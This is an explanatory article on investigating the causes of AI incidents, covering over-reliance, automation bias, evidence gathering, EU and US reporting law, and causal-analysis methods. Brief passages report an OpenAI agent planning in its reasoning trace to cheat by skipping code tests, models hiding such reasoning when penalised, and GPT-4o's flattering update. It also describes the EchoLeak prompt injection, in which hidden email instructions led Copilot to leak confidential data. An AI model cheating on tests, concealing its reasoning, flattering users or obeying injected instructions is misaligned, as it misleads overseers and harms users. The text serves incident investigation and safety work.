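# Root-cause analysis of AI incidents and the role of over-reliance on automated outputs

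## What AI incidents, root causes and over-reliance are

Root-cause analysis of an artificial intelligence (AI) incident means finding out why an AI system contributed to harm and what would have to change to stop it happening again. In many incidents, the system produced a wrong output and the person responsible for checking it let it through. People who have the facts right can call such an event either "AI error" or "user error" (Amazon's label for one of its own incidents), depending on whether they look mainly at the output or at the missed check.

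A doctor might accept a wrong treatment that a diagnostic tool suggested. If the hospital decides the cause was "AI error", it will probably ask the vendor for a better model, and if it decides the cause was "user error", it will probably send the doctor for training. Neither step helps much if the hospital gives its doctors two minutes per patient and they only have time to read the tool's suggestion.

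### Incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published definitions that regulators in different countries can share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

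- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections and the financial system;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

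An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. If an AI tool's error leads a doctor to write a wrong prescription, the event is a hazard when a pharmacist catches the mistake in time and an incident when the patient takes the drug and falls ill. The tool's error and the doctor's conduct are the same in both cases. An investigator who studies only incidents will therefore see few of the checks that worked.

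Perset and Aranda also define a serious AI incident as one that involves death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or comparably grave harm to rights, property or the environment. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

The word "use" makes the definition broad, because it covers uses outside the system's intended purpose and misuse, whether deliberate or not. An event can be an AI incident even if the system worked exactly as its developer intended. Calling an event an AI incident means that harm occurred and an AI system had a part in it, but does not identify who or what failed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a paper for US researchers and policymakers, also defines incidents by their effects. The purposes it lists for incident information include preventing a repeat of past harms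 and evaluating safety measures, both of which require knowing the cause.

### Causes, blame and liability

A root cause is an underlying condition whose removal would have prevented the incident or made its recurrence less likely. An incident may have several root causes. Suppose the diagnostic tool's developer trained it on few patients with kidney disease, the hospital bought it without trying it on such patients, and the screen showed the suggested treatment without the kidney test results. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the patient might well have come to no harm.

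A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse, but that the investigator does not name as its main cause. For example, the doctor may have been eleven hours into a shift. The distinction between a contributing factor and a root cause is partly a matter of judgement. An investigator who learns that the hospital runs such shifts every week may well decide that the rota is a root cause.

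"Probable cause" is narrower. It is the formal causal statement with which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, ends an investigation. The statement can name several conditions together, and contributing factors often follow it. (American criminal law uses the same phrase for the grounds that police need for an arrest. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

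None of these terms assigns blame. Blaming the doctor means claiming that she could and should have acted otherwise, and holding her legally liable requires a court to apply rules about duties and compensation. Under its regulations, the NTSB does not conduct investigations to determine blame or liability. Legal and safety findings can also differ. A court might find the doctor liable because the law makes her responsible for the final decision, while a safety investigator might conclude that another doctor looking at the same screen would have done the same.

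The OECD's reporting form shows how cause and fault get mixed up in practice. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose 29 items for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is how the AI system relates to the incident. The person who files the report can choose among six kinds of link and may tick more than one:

- The direct links are that the system was the primary reason for the incident, that it played a secondary part, or that it failed to detect or respond to something it should have handled.
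- The indirect links are over-reliance and intentional misuse (a single category), human error by a developer, operator or user, and failure to comply with the law.

The OECD's example of over-reliance is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment recommended by an AI tool. This event also fits "direct cause", which covers harm from an erroneous output. Perset and colleagues allow for this overlap, since the links in their scheme are "not mutually exclusive". The reporting form puts over-reliance in the same category as deliberate abuse, such as secret surveillance by facial recognition, although people seldom over-rely on a system on purpose. It also has no category for an employer who set the workload or designed the checking procedure, so a reporter has to put that under "operator error" or "other". Anyone from a regulator to an affected member of the public may fill in the form, often before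 any investigation, so an investigator should treat the reported cause as one person's view and a lead to follow up.

### Over-reliance, trust and misuse

Over-reliance means acting on an automated system's outputs, or delegating tasks to it, beyond what its reliability warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from several disciplines and distinguishes the behaviour of relying from any feeling or attitude behind it. A user can over-rely by adopting a wrong output or by handing over a task they should have kept. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer accepts AI-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

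Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to act well. It makes reliance more likely, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A doctor who thinks a tool is mediocre may accept its suggestion because the waiting room is full, while a colleague who admires the tool may check everything it produces. Whether someone says they trusted the system is therefore weak evidence of whether they over-relied on it. To prove over-reliance, an investigator has to compare what the person did with what the system's record justified.

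The definition includes the phrase "beyond what its reliability warrants" because the same act with the same system can be over-reliance in one job and reasonable in another. Adopting a wrong output is not enough to show over-reliance, though the term is commonly used as shorthand for that. Suppose a clerk works with a system that gets one entry in 10,000 wrong, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking every entry takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, for each error found. If the typical error is a misspelt street name, a clerk who skips the checks is behaving sensibly, even when an error gets through. If the error could be a tenfold overdose, spending 333 hours to find it may be justified.

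Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories. "Use" is switching it on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor or decide badly. "Disuse" is the opposite of over-reliance: neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. "Abuse" is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain.

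Disuse often begins with false alarms. If a fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of normal hours, the operator hears about ten false alarms for every true one. An operator who learns from this to ignore the alarm is being reasonable, but will also ignore it when a fault is real. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

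Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give a real case of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

In writing on AI policy, "misuse" usually means deliberately using a system to do harm, but in research on automation it means over-reliance, generally by someone who meant well.

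### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other available information. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Both can lead to over-reliance, and they appear as two kinds of mistake.

- **An error of commission** is following wrong automated advice. A driver turns into a one-way street because the navigation app told her to, past a sign that forbids it.
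- **An error of omission** is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A man sends a letter that says "form" where he meant "from", because the spellchecker did not underline the word and he did not read the letter again.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on automation bias and complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and concluded that the two overlap because both depend on where a person's attention goes. In their account, automation bias produces omissions as well as commissions. Some researchers separate the two more sharply. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure that people met after a long run of correct automation, and treated wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the sign of complacency.

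According to their review, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An investigator's finding that someone "was not paying attention" is therefore incomplete unless it includes what else that person had to do. Experts are also prone to both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A second checker therefore does not guarantee that over-reliance was avoided, and a person's long experience is poor evidence that it was.

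Some writers do not distinguish between the terms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "automation bias" for all the related problems, including reduced vigilance and excessive delegation. When the term appears in an investigator's findings, it helps to check which sense the investigator meant.

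### Three places where a failure can lie

An investigator can look for the failure in the model, in the person checking it, and in the organisation that designed the check. A model error is a wrong or unsafe output or action by the AI system, whether from a malfunction or a known design limit. An oversight failure occurs when a person or procedure meant to check the system does not stop its error. Organisational decisions can underlie both, including how many outputs one person must review, what that person sees on the screen, and what happens to someone who slows the work by disagreeing with the system. Parasuraman and Riley's "abuse" is a failure at this organisational level, and they observe that it can promote both misuse and disuse among operators.

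Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems. In their account, the US Army ran its Patriot missile system with a bias towards trusting the automation, and the US Navy ran its AEGIS combat system with a bias towards human judgement. Harm occurred in both services. Patriot operators followed incorrect directions from the automation, while the AEGIS case involved a bias against it. Training, doctrine and procedure played a large part in whether operators favoured the automation or human judgement.

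Kahn and colleagues also cite the British Post Office, where 736 sub-postmasters (the people who ran local branches) were wrongly prosecuted on evidence from a faulty accounting system. No AI was involved. People believed the software despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and one researcher quoted in the paper called the affair a "gross failure of management". An inquiry that examined only the software would have missed most of what went wrong.

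### Evidence from current AI tools

Much of the classic research concerns autopilots, alarms and other automation that predates today's AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by an independent team with advisers from more than 30 countries, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It cites studies of AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and a study in which a writing chatbot shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts, and the opinions they held, towards the ones it suggested.

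A randomised experiment had 2,784 participants label data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort and when they held a favourable view of AI. The effort result should matter most to an investigator, because the employer and the software designer decide how much effort a correction takes. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, they are partly responsible for a low rejection rate.

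It is uncertain how far such results apply to a particular workplace. According to Bengio and colleagues, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Investigators have no general rate they could apply to a hospital or a bank. Researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems in real life, and few studies follow users for long.

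One clinical study in the same survey found that three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had fallen by about 6 per cent. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this loss of skill from over-reliance on a given occasion, but it still matters for oversight, because a checker who was competent when the organisation designed the check may be less so a few months later.

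Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can make incidents harder to investigate. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the models' outputs can be partly correct, that they present invented content as confidently as fact, and that they cannot reliably indicate how uncertain an answer is. The error is clear when a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, but when a chatbot writes a three-page case summary with one invented sentence, the investigator first has to work out which sentence the checker should have caught and what information in front of the checker could have revealed the error.

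## Who investigates, and what evidence they can obtain

To explain why a checker let an error through, an investigator needs records of what the AI system produced, what the checker saw and what the checker did next. The companies that built and used the system usually hold those records, and their own decisions may have contributed to the harm. The causes an investigation can find therefore depend partly on who runs it.

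### Four kinds of investigator

Accident boards, regulators, companies and invited reviewers investigate AI incidents. In the table, "deployer" means the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

| Investigator | Independence | Access to evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident board set up by law, such as the NTSB | Separate from both the company and the regulator | Can subpoena records and witnesses | Publishes its findings and recommendations |
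| Regulator | Separate from the company, but its own rules may have contributed | The law usually obliges the company to cooperate | Varies with the law |
| Developer or deployer | None | Full access to its own records | Its own choice, apart from reports it owes to regulators |
| Outside reviewer invited by the developer | Partial, since the developer chose the reviewer | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Whatever the two sides agree |

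Separating the board from the regulator is useful because the board can report failings that the regulator would otherwise have to find in itself. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Ford cars were controlling their own steering and speed while the driver remained responsible for watching the road. The board found that inaction by the US Department of Transportation and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, was hindering crash investigations.

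The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. In letters about the Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked the company and the two agencies to reply within 90 days. It makes replies public and told Ford it would treat a reply marked confidential as no reply.

A company investigating itself can read everything it has recorded and knows the system better than any outsider. However, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers' internal methods are mostly unpublished and follow no common standard, and that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings.

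Developers and deployers have opposing interests. When a doctor accepts an AI tool's wrong treatment suggestion, the vendor looks better if the doctor was careless, and the hospital looks better if the tool was defective. Each holds only part of the evidence, since the vendor has the model's logs and the hospital has the rota and training records. A report by either needs checking against the other's records.

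Invited reviewers can bring expertise that a regulator may lack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026. The reliability of such a review depends partly on who chose the questions, which records the reviewers requested but did not get, and whether the developer could change the text before publication.

### What the law requires companies to explain

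The EU AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 differ on whether a company that reports an incident must also explain its cause. None of their incident-reporting rules requires a finding about human oversight.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

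Article 73 does not specify what the investigation must establish, but it prohibits the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, changed settings, overwritten training data and modified log files as possible alterations. Engineers naturally want to fix a faulty system at once, but the fix can destroy the evidence, so an investigator should make sure that someone copies the system and its logs before anyone repairs it.

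Under the draft guidance, a malfunction is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The malfunction can cause harm indirectly, through what a person does or fails to do. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The AI system still counts as a cause, although the doctor made an error of omission.

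The guidance then excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider might call the doctor's missed diagnosis an unexpected error and report nothing. That argument looks weak, because decades of research have found that people over-rely on automation, and Article 14 of the same Act, on human oversight, explicitly mentions automation bias. But the provider makes the first decision about whether to report, and the draft does not define "unexpected".

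The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the reporting form that accompanies the draft, has one free-text box for root causes, which the provider completes in the final report. The form has a field for whether a professional was operating the system, but none for what that person had to check or whether they checked it. A provider can describe an oversight failure in the free-text box, but it can also complete the form without having looked for one.

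Medical AI mostly falls under different rules. If a high-risk system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and physical harm to a patient falls under medical-device law. As the European Commission notes, that law's definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer. This definition therefore fits cases where a tool's design led the doctor into a mistake more closely than the AI Act's does.

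The date when providers must start complying with Article 73 is uncertain. It was originally 2 August 2026, but six days before that, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, entered into force. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, a provider could argue that it has no duty to report incidents before those dates. A company that has an incident in the meantime needs legal advice on this point.

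The guidance is unsettled too. The AI Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. Its later Omnibus proposal still listed the guidance as in preparation, and no final version appears to have followed.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains an explicit duty to analyse root causes. The Code is voluntary, and this duty applies to companies whose models carry "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's summary, sets out what a signatory must provide:

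- The root-cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented.
- An initial report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must cover the chain of events but can leave out the root-cause analysis.
- The final report, with the analysis, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.
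- The company must keep the documentation for at least five years.

A developer's root-cause analysis can stop at the model's output. Suppose a model writes insecure code and an engineer at a bank installs it without reading it. The developer must explain why the model wrote the code, but not why nobody read it. The analysis may mention the engineer's approval without explaining it, and the developer may not know about the approval unless the bank reports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that signatories must give users and downstream developers clear channels for reporting incidents, which could help developers get this information.

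As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, but it need not include a root-cause analysis. The definition of a critical safety incident centres on catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control, so a failure by hospital or bank staff to check a model's output would seldom qualify.

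### Evidence about the AI system

None of these rules includes a procedure for tracing an AI system's error to its causes. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as web browsers or payment accounts. They sort possible causes into three categories and match each category to the records that could confirm or rule it out.

| Category | What it includes | Main records needed to test it |
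|---|---|---|
| System factors: how the developer built the agent | Training data and feedback; learning methods; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions); scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | System prompt; scaffolding logs; technical documentation; change logs |
| Contextual factors: the conditions of the particular task | Unclear or conflicting instructions; unavailable or faulty tools; false, missing or malicious information | User prompts; web pages and other material the agent read; tool versions, permissions and errors |
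| Cognitive errors: how the agent handled the task | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | Reasoning traces; the agent's responses and actions |

The agent's reasoning traces, responses and actions can also help to test the other two categories, as can timestamps and similar log data.

System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so a single factor can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI could offer this only as a hypothesis even with full access to its own records, so an outsider with a partial change log would have had little chance of finding the cause.

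Contextual factors can make a normally reliable agent fail. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that bases its advice on each customer's order history. When a limit on requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. Investigators would find nothing wrong by testing the model, but they would find the blocked request in the tool's error log.

To illustrate the four cognitive errors, the paper describes a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website through the payment company Stripe. The assistant could:

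- overlook code that already exists and plan a duplicate (observation);
- miss the fact that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly (understanding);
- build its own form for card details when Stripe offers safer components (decision-making);
- leave out the code that handles errors (action).

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable faults, without assuming that agents think as people do. They say cognitive errors come closest to the harm but arise from system and contextual factors. A finding that "the agent misunderstood the request", like one that "the driver was not paying attention", is therefore incomplete because it leaves out those factors.

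The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that did not catch the malicious input or the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error remains unknown. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two errors would probably need different fixes, and the public advisories did not contain the logs or reasoning traces that could show which one occurred.

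For an incident of this kind, an investigator should ask the developer and the deployer for:

- the exact version of the model and the software around it, with settings such as temperature (which controls how random the outputs are), so that someone can rerun the task;
- the complete prompts, including the system prompt and any documents or web pages that entered the model's input;
- activity logs for every component, because a filter or a second model may have changed the output on its way to the user;
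- the tool calls, with what the agent attempted, what the tool returned and the state of the tool before and after (the contents of a shopping cart, for example);
- any reasoning traces.

Investigators need to act quickly because developers delete logs. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a bank discovers in June that an agent sent a payment to the wrong account in April, the developer's logs may already be gone. The reporting deadlines in EU law do not prevent this, because they start when the provider learns of the incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that developers can extend, with longer periods for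 riskier work such as financial decisions. Longer storage increases the risk to privacy, since the logs can contain personal data.

A reasoning trace, the text that some models generate while working towards an answer, can be very informative. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But research cited by Ezell and colleagues found that traces do not always reflect the process that produced the answer. Developers can also accidentally make traces less reliable, because penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

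An investigator should treat the system's reasoning trace as a lead and compare it with the logged actions. An incriminating trace is stronger evidence when the actions match it, but a trace with nothing suspicious does not rule out a bad plan. If the developer can provide the same version of the system, the investigator can also rerun the task several times without the suspected cause, such as a misleading web page, to see whether the error disappears.

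### Evidence about the interface and the person

Ezell and colleagues' framework does not cover the errors of a person who oversees the agent. It includes people who write unclear instructions, raters whose feedback shaped the training, and users who give the agent too much access, but the only cognitive errors it covers are the agent's. If a manager approves an agent's payment to a fraudulent account, the framework can help explain the payment but has no category for the manager's approval.

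An investigator can fill this gap by applying the same four functions to the manager. Did the screen show the account number, and did she look at it? Did she know that the supplier had always used a different account? Did she have a reason to approve the payment anyway, such as an instruction to clear the queue by noon? If she tried to reject it, did the system stop the payment? Answering these questions requires evidence about the interface, the manager, and the employer that set the conditions for both.

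For the interface, the investigator should secure:

- what the screen displayed at the moment of the decision, preferably by running the same software version, since the vendor may have redesigned the screen;
- the warnings that appeared, together with the number of other warnings the person saw that day;
- the defaults, such as whether the software had already selected "accept" and how many steps a rejection took;
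- the permissions, meaning what the system could do without approval and who had allowed it.

General warnings need particular care because they can omit specific limits. The NTSB reports that Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control in the crashed cars not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because of concerns about false alarms and sudden braking. The owner's manual warned that the system "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not mention this limit.

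Automated records of a person's behaviour can also mislead. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's camera classed the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the final five seconds. NTSB investigators had another driver sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The camera classed his gaze as forward too. The original record was therefore compatible with phone use, which the board considered likely. Entries such as "driver attentive" or "document viewed" are themselves automated outputs, and investigators who accept them without testing them risk over-relying on them.

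The evidence about the person should cover six things.

- **Time spent checking.** Timestamps show how long an output was open before the person approved it. If a clerk approved 60 ten-page reports in an hour, she had one minute for each. A longer interval does not prove that she read the report, and a short one may follow a check she made elsewhere.
- **Edits.** Comparing the system's draft with the final version can show which parts the person worked on. An absence of edits is ambiguous, since the draft may have been correct.
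- **Past overrides.** The investigator should find out how often this person and their colleagues rejected the system's outputs. The figure means little without the system's error rate. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a careful checker will reject very few.
- **Workload.** This includes the length of the queue, the hours already worked, any targets and the other tasks that competed for attention.
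- **Training.** The records should show whether the employer explained the system's typical errors and gave staff practice in catching them. A signed attendance sheet shows neither.
- **Interviews.** Logs cannot reveal why someone approved an output. The investigator should talk to the person early, before other people's accounts colour their memory, and ask colleagues how they normally do the same job.

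Staff will probably speak more freely if their employer does not use the interviews for discipline. Colleagues' accounts can also reveal that everyone skips a check in the written procedure.

### What missing records cost

The NTSB's investigation of the two Ford crashes depended largely on data that Ford had recorded voluntarily. Federal rules for event data recorders, the "black boxes" in cars, cover basic measurements such as speed. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires a car to record how its partial automation was operating. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording time from five to 20 seconds, but did not add a requirement to record data about automation.

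The recorded data were incomplete for both crashes. In the San Antonio crash, the module that stores automation data and images of the road ahead did not capture the collision. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, although its hazard lights were flashing afterwards. The NTSB could not determine why the module had not captured the crash. The programme that continuously sent automation data from the car to Ford provided none for the last five and a half minutes before impact, but other wireless data showed that the driver received two alerts in the final 30 seconds. In Philadelphia, the module captured the crash but stored only the last two seconds before it, with very low-resolution images. The continuous wireless data covered none of that trip.

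Both cars had a form of cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, with a tolerance of up to 20 mph. By design, the cars did not record whether this feature was on or which speed limit it had detected. The car in Philadelphia was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and investigators could not tell from its records whether the feature was off or had allowed that speed because it had detected the wrong limit. The NTSB listed Ford's inadequate integration of this feature with the partial automation among the contributing factors.

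The NTSB needed Ford's support to read even the existing data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. Without that support, neither the NTSB nor the police could have determined whether the automation was on when the cars crashed. A subpoena can only force a company to hand over records that exist, so it cannot recover data that the car never stored.

In the San Antonio crash, more evidence survived about the driver than about the car. The driver-monitoring module had stored where the driver looked during the last five seconds, but the module with the images of the road had stored nothing of the crash. An investigator could describe the driver's glances to a tenth of a second but had to infer what the car had detected. Anyone relying only on the recorded data could easily have blamed the driver alone. The NTSB examined both the driver and the car,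 and named the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor.

Missing data also distort national crash data. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve partial automation, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after about a month. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its incidents from data its cars transmitted. Ford's wireless programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Differences in how cars perform may explain part of the gap, but the NTSB considers its size a sign of another cause and concludes that the database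 probably misses some crashes.

The NTSB first recommended standard data on vehicle automation in 2017. NHTSA planned a proposal but dropped it in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require, at a minimum, records of whether the automation was available, whether it was engaged or had rejected an attempt to engage it, which alerts the driver received and which systems had faults. That minimum does not expressly include what the car's sensors detected, although the NTSB listed hazard detection among the information investigators lack.

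## Choosing a method of causal analysis

After investigators have secured the logs, screens and interviews, they have to work out which facts explain the harm. They can use several established methods, two of which can yield different causes from the same evidence, as the following invented case shows.

### An invented outage

A company runs an online booking service for medical clinics on two database servers. The service slows down, and an engineer asks the company's AI assistant how to repair the fault. The assistant retrieves an internal page that describes server B as a spare, and recommends a command that shuts server B down and rebuilds it. The page is out of date, because server B has held the live bookings since a migration in March. A second person must approve any command on these servers. A colleague approves this one after 40 seconds, and the service is down for three hours.

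Suppose the investigators also establish the following:

- Nobody had the job of updating internal pages after the migration. Two weeks before the outage, another engineer wrote in a chat channel that the page was wrong, and nobody acted on it.
- The assistant's answer contained the command and a confident one-sentence explanation, but not the date of the page. The supplier offers a setting that displays the date of each source, and the company had left it off.
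- The approval screen did not show which server was live. To find out, the approver would have had to look in a separate inventory, which takes about five minutes.
- The approver had a target of two minutes per request. The team lead had set it before the company introduced the assistant, and the number of requests had doubled since then.
- The servers accepted a shutdown command for the live database without further confirmation.
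- Managers tracked how quickly engineers repaired faults, but nobody counted how often the assistant's commands were wrong.

Whether the approver over-relied on the assistant depends on how reliable the assistant was, which nobody at the company knows. The methods of causal analysis differ in how they treat possible over-reliance.

### Five Whys

Five Whys requires a one-line statement of the problem and a few people who know the work. They ask why the problem happened, then why that cause occurred, and continue for about five rounds. The last answer is the root cause. The method comes from Toyota's production system, and *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) describes it as one of the most widely taught approaches to root-cause analysis in healthcare.

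One team might analyse the outage like this:

1. Why was the service down? A command shut down the live database.
2. Why did the engineer submit that command? The assistant recommended it.
3. Why did the assistant recommend it? It had retrieved a page that described server B as a spare.
4. Why was the page wrong? Nobody had updated it after the migration.
5. Why not? Nobody had the job of doing so.

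The root cause is that the internal pages have no owner, and the approver does not appear at all. Another team might start from the approval:

1. Why was the service down? The approver passed a command that shut down the live database.
2. Why did he pass it? He did not check which server was live.
3. Why not? The check takes five minutes and he had two.
4. Why only two? The target dated from when there were half as many requests.
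5. Why had nobody changed it? Managers were watching repair times, which were improving.

Every answer in both chains is true. If the second team had answered its third question with "he trusted the assistant" and stopped, it would have named over-reliance as the root cause and probably recommended training.

Card shows the same problem in the case of a hospital that gave a drug to the wrong patient. One causal chain leads from an unchecked wristband to a badly designed wristband printer. Another leads to the way the hospital bought its equipment. A third starts with two patients with similar names in one room, passes through a norovirus outbreak among the nurses, and ends with a culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram of the incident had 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. Investigators using Five Whys would have targeted one or possibly two of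 these causes and factors for action, less than 3 per cent of the total.

Card also rejects the assumption that the last answer is the best place to act. In the hospital, a scanner that blocked staff from giving a drug until they checked the wristband would have done more good than a better printer. In the invented outage, neither team's chain includes a block on shutting down the live database, though one would have prevented the harm regardless of what was written on the page or who approved the command.

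People who use Five Whys can answer some of these criticisms. Five is only a rule of thumb, and Card cites one advocate who treats the questions as one part of a much larger problem-solving process. A Toyota manager warned that the answers should come from observation on the spot rather than quick deduction. A team can also run a separate chain for each safeguard that failed, though Card notes that hospitals have seldom taught the method that way. He would reserve Five Whys for the classroom. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) is nearly as cautious. It recommends the method for a "very superficial review of a simple problem" and describes it as unsuitable as a key technique for patient safety incidents in complex systems.

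### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis, which dates from work at Bell Laboratories in 1961, starts from a precisely defined unwanted event (the "top event") and requires knowledge of how each part of the system can fail. The analyst works downwards, asking at each step what would have to happen for the event above to occur. The analyst joins conditions with an AND gate if all of them are necessary, or with an OR gate if any one of them is enough.

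In the outage, the top event is that a command shuts down the live bookings database. Four branches lead to it through an AND gate:

- **The engineer receives a wrong command.** An OR gate joins three ways this can happen: the assistant retrieves an outdated page, it misinterprets a correct page, or the engineer names the wrong server in her question.
- **The engineer submits the command** without noticing the error.
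- **The approver passes the command.** An OR gate joins two possibilities: he does not check which server is live, or he checks and the inventory is wrong.
- **The servers accept the command** because they have no block on shutting down a live database.

A minimal cut set is a combination of lowest-level events that is just sufficient to produce the top event. This tree has six, because there are three ways to get a wrong command and two ways to approve it. One of them caused the outage: the outdated page, the engineer's missed error, the skipped check and the missing block. The analyst would name the whole combination as the cause. An AND gate joins the branches, so removing any one of these events would have prevented the outage. The tree also shows weaknesses that did no harm this time, such as a possible error in the inventory.

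With reliable figures, an analyst can estimate how often the top event will occur. Suppose one request in 1,000 produces a dangerous command, the engineer and the approver each miss half of these, and the servers block none. If the two people's misses are independent, the rate of outages is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 4,000 requests. But if both judge the command by the same confidently worded explanation, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the rate could be as high as one in 2,000, in which case the approver adds no protection. An analyst who treats the two checks as independent when both people rely on the same AI output will therefore underestimate the risk.

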